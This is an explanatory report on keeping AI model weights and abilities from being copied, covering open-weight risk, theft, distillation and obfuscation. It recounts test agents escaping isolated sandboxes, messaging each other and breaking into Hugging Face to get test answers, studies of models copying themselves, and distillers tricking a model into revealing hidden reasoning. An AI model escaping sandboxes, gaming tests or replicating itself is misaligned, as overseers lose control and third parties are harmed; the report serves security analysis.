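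A company or hospital that runs its own copy of a model does not have to send confidential data to anyone. The model can run offline, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can fine-tune it themselves. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai and so have a stake in the matter, add that open weights spread the ability to develop and govern AI beyond a few countries and firms.

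Open models are often cheaper as well, including for attackers. At the developers' own prices, a long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

Defenders use these models too. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, said this was overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a criminal group can.

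Both have a point. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and could deploy a new model in an emergency, which most hospitals could not. The case shows that an open model can be useful in defense, but not how much worse Hugging Face would have done with a hosted one. By running the model on its own machines, Hugging Face at least avoided needing an outside company's permission.

### Marginal risk

Hardly anyone proposes judging an open model by everything bad that someone could do with it, since a person could do some of those things with a search engine. The usual measure is marginal risk:

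marginal risk = risk if the weights are public − risk if they are not

The second term includes books, websites, hosted models and the open models that already exist. Unlike a book, a model can answer follow-up questions and help when something goes wrong. An equally capable hosted model can do that too, so a public model mainly adds the loss of control, because its refusals are unreliable, nobody monitors its use, and it can't be withdrawn.

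Hosted models are not perfectly safe, which reduces the difference between them and models with public weights. In the tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time when given ten tries. But a host can notice repeated attempts and close the account.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b show that the risk added by releasing a model's weights depends on which other open models are available. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to see how much harm someone could do with it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on a test of practical biological knowledge, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model. The best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. However,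 two Chinese open models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss. It therefore added little to what open models could already do, though it would have added a great deal if no open models of that quality had existed. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add somewhat to the biological capabilities already available, and the company released the model.

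Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If ten releases in a row each raise the chance of a successful attack by a tenth, every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, but the chance will have risen to 2.6 times its original level. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible way to judge a single release, but it misses how the increases compound over a series.

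The answer also depends on the attacker. Zhang proposes that developers define the attacker they are worried about before they test, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. A government weapons program may gain little from a public model because it already employs experts. A lone novice may gain much more if the model supplies the knowledge they lack and they can't get past a hosted model's safeguards. Testing has limits even when the attacker is clearly defined. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

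The harm that public weights can do also depends on when they are released. In the months before GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. An attacker who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September therefore faced better-protected targets than in April 2026. GLM-5.3 was also somewhat weaker, scoring 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index to Mythos Preview's 165. For these reasons, the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release don't support Lambert's inference that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April.

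## Can private weights be kept from leaving?

When hackers broke into the AI hosting company Fireworks in October 2026, the company canceled the credentials they had used and issued new ones. An owner can't cancel stolen weights this way, because a copy keeps working for as long as the thief has it. A single successful theft is therefore enough for the owner to lose control of the model, even if every other attempt fails.

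When someone steals a copy of a model's weights, the owner still has the original, so it may never find out about the theft. RAND's researchers note that most long-running intrusions by skilled groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts they spoke to said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew about had never become public.

### Five levels of security

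For a 2024 study, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery of staff and armed break-ins. They found real cases of nearly all of these methods, though mostly against targets other than AI companies. They also sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and described the security that would probably stop each class.

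| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, software updates, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ways to use the weights without reading out the file, two independent layers of security |
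| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on output built into the hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Storage with no network connection to the outside, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

The study's most urgent recommendations are that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, let fewer people reach them, watch for insider threats, and pay outside experts to try to steal the weights. These measures are fairly ordinary, and the researchers thought a developer could carry out most of them within about a year. They also warned that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Excellent network security won't stop a bribed employee or protect a second copy left on a less secure machine.

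In 2024 they considered SL5 out of reach. Some of the equipment did not exist, and developing it might take five years.

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that only a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, which others called unnecessary or impractical. The study also left open which models deserve this protection. (Muffett's answer, that none do, rests on how quickly rivals catch up.)

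### What developers say they have reached

Leading developers have said little publicly about which security level they meet. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If so, a determined intelligence agency could probably steal the weights of most frontier models. But this is one person's estimate, and outsiders have little to check it against.

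Companies' own statements tend to describe security measures or goals. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter security for its most capable model, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It said the measures were aimed mainly at skilled attackers outside governments. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels to set targets for models with particular dangerous abilities, but setting those targets does not show that the company has met them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions tighter control of access to weights but does not give a security level.

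Companies have good reason to withhold some details of their defenses, because publishing them would help attackers. An outside auditor could confirm a company's security level without publishing those details.

According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top security level into a standard that companies can adopt, and another organization is designing highly secure computing clusters. The developers' security teams are trying not to slow research down, according to the same newsletter. This will be hard at the upper levels, where RAND's researchers expected security to reduce convenience and productivity considerably.

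### Encryption and limits on outgoing data

Encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone without the key. The owner then has to keep perhaps 32 bytes secret instead of a terabyte or more, and can store the key in a separate, better-guarded system. However, ordinary chips can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the machine has to decrypt them before it runs the model. Special hardware can protect the decrypted weights.

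A short key could leave the building in someone's memory, but the weights of a large model could not. If the owner caps the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights, the cap sets the least time a thief needs to send them out. For a file the size of Kimi K3's, 1.56 terabytes, the times are:

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 21 minutes |
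| 100 megabits a second | 35 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 14 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 144 days |

The cap applies only to outgoing data, so researchers can still bring in training data at full speed. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced early controls of this kind and hoped to make the limits low enough that a thief would very probably be caught before finishing.

The delay is useful only if someone is watching. If the owner has a chance *d* of noticing the theft on any given day, the chance that the thief finishes a transfer of *t* days unnoticed is

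(1 − *d*)ᵗ

With a 10% chance of detection each day, a thief who needs 21 minutes to transfer the weights almost always succeeds. One who needs 14 days succeeds about 22% of the time, and one who needs 144 days succeeds about once in four million attempts. If the owner's monitoring is so poor that an intrusion lasts two years on average, the 14-day transfer succeeds 98% of the time and the 144-day transfer 82%. A long, steady flow of data should be easier to spot than a quiet intruder, so the thief's true chances in this second case are probably lower.

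RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A rough calculation suggests why they might disagree. Text takes up about four bytes per token, so a server that writes 5,000 tokens a second for all its users together needs to send out only 20 kilobytes a second. At that rate, K3's weights would take two and a half years to leave. A company with 1,000 such servers needs to send out 1,000 times as much, which would be enough to carry the weights out in less than 22 hours. So a cap on each server works well against a thief who controls one server, but much less well against one who controls them all. Services that produce images or video need far higher limits.

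Size also protects only large models. A 13-gigabyte model could leave through the 10-megabit limit in about three hours.

A network limit can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk drive, and one small drive can hold K3. RAND's upper security levels therefore include physical rules, such as a ban on personal devices near the machines that store the weights.

### What thieves have taken so far

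The two best-known losses of model weights were leaks, apparently by people who already had legitimate access to the files. LLaMA leaked in 2023. In January 2024, an employee of a Mistral AI customer posted a compressed copy of a Mistral model online, as Mistral's chief executive confirmed. RAND's researchers counted these as one certain and one arguable case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

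The Fireworks breach is closer to a theft by outsiders. On 6 October 2026 the company found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first public notice, it reported no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On 24 October hackers got into its development machines through a cloud provider that hosted the machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money.

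An updated notice on 9 November added that the hackers had accessed some customers' datasets and weights. Press accounts differ on the state of the weights: *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes them as incomplete, and *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) as unfinished. The difference matters because files with missing parts might not run, whereas weights from partway through training could be a working model, though worse than the final one. The hackers may have accessed the files without copying them, but the owners should assume they were copied.

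The group's usual business is apparently LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to AI services and resell it while the victim pays the bill. 林 cites research by Google and its security firm Mandiant that found this can cost a victim up to $100,000 a day. LLMjacking lets criminals use a model without having its weights or a machine to run them on.

Other thieves have taken information about AI systems without taking a model. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and stolen details of the company's AI designs from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centers. Ding had uploaded files to a personal account for about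 a year before Google noticed.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that algorithmic secrets are harder to guard than weights. A new training method may be recorded in code, documents and chat messages and known to dozens of employees, any of whom could reveal it in conversation. Limiting outgoing data wouldn't prevent that. But unlike someone who steals the weights, a thief who learns the method still has to pay for a training run.

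None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's complete weights by an outsider, though a successful theft might never become known.

### Programs that copy themselves

An AI agent that can run commands might copy its own weights to another machine, so human thieves are no longer the only concern. Self-copying programs are much older than such agents. In 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wrote an experimental virus, a program that alters other programs to include a copy of itself. He tested it on a shared computer with the administrators' permission. In each of five trials, it gained full control of the system in under an hour, spreading to users' files when they ran infected programs.

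Cohen also proved that no program can correctly identify every virus. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the answer is "not a virus", and does nothing if the answer is "virus". Either answer would be wrong. Practical antivirus programs can still catch most viruses, but they can't avoid some errors.

A worm can spread between computers without attaching itself to another program. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one that reached about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet, by the usual estimate. The worm checked whether each machine was already running a copy, but one time in seven it installed itself anyway. Copies accumulated until machines slowed to a halt. Morris had a friend post instructions for stopping the worm, but it had disrupted the network so badly that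 few people received them in time.

A large AI model is much bulkier to spread than the Morris worm, a small program that ran on ordinary computers, so researchers have separately tested the skills that spreading would require. *RepliBench* (2025), from AISI, divides the problem into four parts: getting money and computing power, getting weights out of a company, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tried them on five leading models. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the groups, but in only 9 on the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

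In December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It still thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems could make a running copy of themselves without human help, including one with only 14 billion weights. This result is more alarming, but the test was easier because the systems already had access to their own files and a suitable computer. They did not have to steal the files or find another machine. The result shows that fairly small models can do the copying itself.

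A copy of a large model would still need somewhere to run. Renting a server with eight B300 chips at $5 per chip per hour would cost $960 a day, or about $350,000 a year, and the copy would have to earn or steal that much without attracting attention. LLMjacking can cost a victim as much as $100,000 a day, which would pay for about 100 such servers. But the victim eventually sees the bill, and the machines' owner can switch them off. The copy would have to keep finding new machines and move 1.56 terabytes to each of them.

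A small model could run on a home computer and spread more like the Morris worm. It would also be less capable, and so presumably worse at breaking into computers and evading pursuers. Defenders will lose some of that advantage as small models improve.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it had never meant to release could hack (OpenAI, 2026). It had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran them as agents on isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access.

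The agents got onto the internet anyway. They also left messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Many had been stuck. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They took login credentials, some private test data and four private collections of code. Neither company lists model weights among the stolen material. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

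The agents' own weights didn't move either. The models ran on OpenAI's machines throughout and controlled Hugging Face's servers from there. An agent can therefore do damage on another company's servers while its developer keeps the only copy of the model and can end the attack by shutting it down. OpenAI would have lost that option if the agents had copied their weights elsewhere.

OpenAI was slow to use the evidence of what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and the next day it connected them to the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that its current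 monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Fortunately, the agents were after test answers. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's account mentions credentials and network settings, not weights. But the episode shows that an AI agent inside a company can be an insider threat, much like the disgruntled employee in RAND's third class of attackers. The agent may also work faster than any employee.

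OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down the research model's whole family and secured the weights. It then moved them to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations, and began replacing the encryption keys. On 29 July it shut down a version from the same family that it had missed.

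## Can a model's abilities be copied without its weights?

Distillation lets a company imitate a hosted model by training another model on its answers. Encryption and caps on outgoing data do little to prevent this, because the model is only useful if customers receive its answers.

In distillation, a "student" model learns from answers supplied by a "teacher" model. Most distillation is uncontroversial, and large developers routinely distill their own models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The disputes of 2026 are about companies that distilled a competitor's model against the competitor's rules.

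### From answers to a new model

The trainer starts with prompts that exercise the skills the student should have. For programming, these might be several thousand bug reports from real projects. A script sends the prompts to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. Bad code is easy to filter out because the script can run it. The training software then adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability it assigns to each token of the teacher's answer to each prompt.

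How much the student can learn from one answer depends on what the teacher's owner reveals. Before a language model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the trainer can see all of these, the loss (the measure of error) at each position is

*L* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

where the sum covers every token *v*, *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the trainer sees only the text, the loss is

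*L* = −log *q*(*y*)

where *y* is the token the teacher picked.

If the teacher picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, the second formula averages out to the first over many answers. But each answer contains much less information than the full probabilities. Suppose the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 90% of the time and Sydney 6%. The full probabilities give both numbers at once. With text alone, the trainer would need about 560 answers to estimate the 6% with a standard error of one percentage point.

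A student model can learn a lot from the small probabilities its teacher gives to wrong answers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a student to recognize handwritten digits without showing it a single 3. After they corrected for the missing digit, the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

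Companies that host models don't reveal the full probabilities behind each output, so outsiders have to train on the text the models produce. For this reason, Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most of what people now call distillation would be better called "synthetic data."

Hosting companies used to reveal more, and in 2024 Carlini and colleagues used this to recover some actual weights. A language model's last step multiplies an internal list of *d* numbers, *h*, by a table of weights *W* that has one row for each token:

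*z* = *Wh*

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovers a model's final layer through its public interface. That layer multiplies a list of *d* numbers by a matrix *W* to produce tens of thousands of scores, which the model turns into probabilities. Because the scores are computed from only *d* numbers, they can vary in only *d* independent ways. The researchers found *d* by collecting more than *d* sets of scores and counting the independent directions among them. They also worked out *W*, up to a change of coordinates. For less than $20, they recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack never reached the deeper layers, so it could not have produced a working copy of either model.

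### What a student learns

A model trained cheaply on another model's answers can seem better than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters thought many of their answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the models hardly improved on tests of skills that the training answers barely covered, including factual knowledge.

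Ways of working transfer much better. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 problems, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips, and the model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the model presumably knew most of it already and learned to work through problems at length.

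In DeepSeek's own experiments, larger students came closer to the teacher's performance, but none matched it. In 2025 the company trained several Qwen models on the same 800,000 examples, produced largely with its R1 model. On the same competition, the student with 1.5 billion weights scored 29%, the one with 7 billion scored 56% and the one with 32 billion scored 73%, compared with R1's 80%. The 32-billion-weight model scored only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead, so copying worked far better for that model than learning independently.

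A student usually needs reinforcement learning to outperform its teacher. It has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's, and Lambert notes that generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. Answers from a strong teacher can also make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. A company that wants to compete at the frontier therefore still needs a good base model, many chips and skilled researchers. Distillation can ease a shortage of chips, though, because the teacher's owner supplies the computing power to produce the answers.

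Safeguards transfer poorly because the student doesn't receive the host's filters, and a distiller has little reason to train it on refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports, without giving figures, that in the company's own experiments, distillation could help a student gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers it trained on contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to better general reasoning, which helps with almost every task.

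### The accusations of 2026

When R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' reasoning. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

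In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that the alleged extraction involved almost 25,000 accounts over about six weeks. Anthropic wanted the government's help, partly because current export controls don't cover this kind of distillation (Osmonbekov, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, 2026).

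In a joint advisory on 8 September, the US agencies for electronic intelligence, cybersecurity and federal policing (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

In its September report, Anthropic accused seven laboratories and gave counts for five. The counts cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives the daily average for each.

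| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

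The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that resold access to American models.

Not every exchange in the table became a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The data that DeepSeek's customers unknowingly sent to an American company included live passwords for a Russian government database.

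The allegation about Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that later produced working attacks on Firefox, may be the most important for safety. Before releasing it, Zhipu reportedly built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws. It reportedly first tried to collect solutions from Anthropic's Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and then collected them from another American company's best model. If this account is right, distillation contributed to one of the most dangerous abilities yet found in a public model.

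Anthropic used internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies to attribute the February campaigns. Outsiders cannot check most of this. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American think tank that is itself worried about distillation, describes the February and June counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

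The agencies' advisory contains at least one mistake. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. It also says Moonshot AI distilled gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone use. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, though they don't refute its main charge.

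China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). China also warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. It told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model included some AI-written text. According to SCSP, Alibaba's denial was about a separate allegation over its supply of chips.

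Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. A Fudan University memo (2026) points out that the February announcement also argued for US controls on chip exports. Fortune (2026) brings up Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright lawsuit by authors whose books the company had downloaded from pirate sites.

### How much of the progress does distillation explain?

Neither Anthropic nor the US government has published a figure for how much distillation improved the Chinese companies' models. In February Anthropic wrote that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on American models. The agencies went further and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, but they inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The number of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried but doesn't measure how much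 its model improved. To measure that, someone would have to train the same base model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without, and keep everything else the same.

Anthropic came closest to this in an experiment it reported in October. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, or 8.6 points lower. But we can't tell how much either kind of training added without the student's score before distillation.

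In February, Lambert independently estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot AI had collected 150–400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens of example answers used for Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert worked on. Lambert thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model, but did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' abilities. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seemed too few to matter.

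The later figures weaken that last judgment. Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July as it had earlier. Under Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to 1.5–3.8 trillion tokens.

Distillation is also cheap compared with frontier training. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million tokens of K3's output, so 150–400 billion tokens would cost about $2–6 million. That is thousands of times the cost of copying K3's files, but only about 1% of the cost of a $400 million training run. Training the student model costs extra.

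Trends in test scores don't settle the question. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly 26 points in September 2023 and 3 in January 2025. By November 2025 it had grown to about 9, even though, according to the agencies, more Chinese companies began distilling American models that year. The wider gap doesn't show that distillation was useless, since the gap also depends on chips, each side's own research and how fast American companies progressed.

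Distillation probably helped the accused laboratories catch up sooner in programming and other agent work, where Claude was strong and they concentrated their requests. It probably contributed much less to the base models and training systems that let them use Claude's answers. DeepSeek's experiments support both points, since R1's examples improved every student model but improved the larger ones much more.

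### Defenses and what they cost

Hosting companies try to identify distillers by looking for shared payment methods, many accounts sending similar requests, and new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. They can also ask suspicious customers for proof of identity. But resellers quickly replace the accounts they lose, and Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

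Another defense is to hide the model's reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Anthropic shows customers a summary and keeps the original encrypted. Distillers responded by tricking Claude into writing its reasoning out again, for example by asking for a translation. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign.

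Anthropic has since made such tricks harder. Its *Preserved thinking* describes a check that rejects a request if someone has edited the conversation that came before the encrypted reasoning, since such edits are a common way to expose that reasoning. The company also uses software to detect and block extraction attempts, and lowers usage limits for persistent offenders. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the new methods cut the data harvested by about 90 to 99 percent.

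Even that may leave distillers with enough exchanges to be useful. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models. Anthropic's figure may also leave out extraction that the company failed to detect. Nor can Anthropic take back answers that distillers have already saved. At four bytes a token, 400 billion tokens take up 1.6 terabytes, about the size of Kimi K3's weights, and are just as easy to copy.

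Distillers can also buy transcripts from resellers or switch to a less protected teacher model, as Zhipu did. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) is pessimistic about stopping them. Lambert thinks that fully preventing distillation is almost impossible while a company sells programmers direct access to its models. A company could offer its best models only inside its own products, but Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory would give up a service as important as direct access.

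These defenses also affect ordinary users. Anthropic's detection software wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but that could still mean almost 100,000 mistakes a day on a service with 100 million daily requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake. Some developers have to rewrite programs that shorten or edit earlier parts of a long conversation. They can have the old reasoning removed instead, but the model may then write many more tokens, which the developers pay for. The defenses also reduce Anthropic's revenue, since according to 许 it has turned away paying traffic amounting to trillions of tokens.

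Researchers lose a useful source of data when companies hide their models' reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, used reasoning that Google showed users at the time but has since hidden. Companies' terms have long barred customers from using a model's answers to build a competitor. Academics and small developers used to worry about these terms, though Lambert knew of no action against any of the smaller groups.

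The agencies recommend a more aggressive defense, which is to subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers so that the data are less useful. This would be harder to evade than a block, because the distiller wouldn't know which answers had been altered. But an honest customer under suspicion wouldn't know either, and might rely on a bad answer.

Anthropic tried something similar with Fable 5, for a different purpose. If Anthropic detected frontier model development, it made Claude less helpful without telling the user. It disclosed the policy in a long technical document but not in the launch announcement. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes a "huge outcry", after which Anthropic apologized and promised to make the restriction visible. Fable 5's safeguard against distillation had been visible from the start.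 As *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* explains, it passes a suspicious request to a weaker model and informs the user.

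## Can a program be made usable but not copyable?

Keeping a model on its developer's machines protects the weights, but some customers can't or won't send their data to another company. Ideally, the developer would give these customers a copy they could run but not duplicate. But an ordinary program is a string of bits, and anyone who can read it can copy it. The developer therefore has to disguise the string, tie it to a particular device, or keep an essential part of it somewhere else.

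### Obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. In an informal essay, the cryptographer Boaz Barak describes a familiar cycle in which a company adopts an obfuscator, a hacker breaks it, and somebody builds another. Without a definition of what an obfuscator should guarantee, nobody could prove that one worked.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) defines an ideally obfuscated program as a "virtual black box", meaning that anything someone can efficiently compute from its text, they could also compute just by giving it inputs and seeing the outputs. The paper proves that no method can achieve this for every program.

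The proof uses two small programs and two random secrets, α and β, each *k* bits long:

- C outputs β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 if it isn't.

Someone who has the text of C and D, however scrambled, can run D on C and get 1. Running D on Z, a program that always outputs zeros, gives 0, so the text is enough to tell C from Z. Someone who can only use the programs as black boxes, by sending them inputs, would have to guess one of the secrets to notice any difference, and with *k* = 128 each guess has about one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right.

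The researchers then combined the two programs into one. They also built programs whose entire source code anyone can recover from any working version. They acknowledge that these examples are contrived, and the theorem doesn't rule out hiding some useful programs.

A weaker goal turned out to be possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For example, it would hide whether a program computed (*x* + 1)² or *x*² + 2*x* + 1. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) notes that this is equivalent to the best obfuscation any efficient method can provide. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to build it from four mathematical assumptions that researchers had studied for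 years. Earlier constructions had needed new assumptions, several of which proved false.

Obfuscation still takes an enormous amount of computation. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) estimates that its method makes one step of the process at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, yet still calls the technique "far from practical". A related project, PSE's *Machina iO*, aims to obfuscate a function with an input of at least 64 bits. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 17 bits to identify each token, so 64 bits would hold fewer than four tokens.

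Even perfect obfuscation wouldn't prevent copying. As Barak and colleagues point out, anyone who has an obfuscated program can reproduce it. The copy would run as well as the original. Obfuscation might be more useful against tampering, since a holder who couldn't understand the weights would find it harder to train away a model's refusals.

### Trusted execution environments

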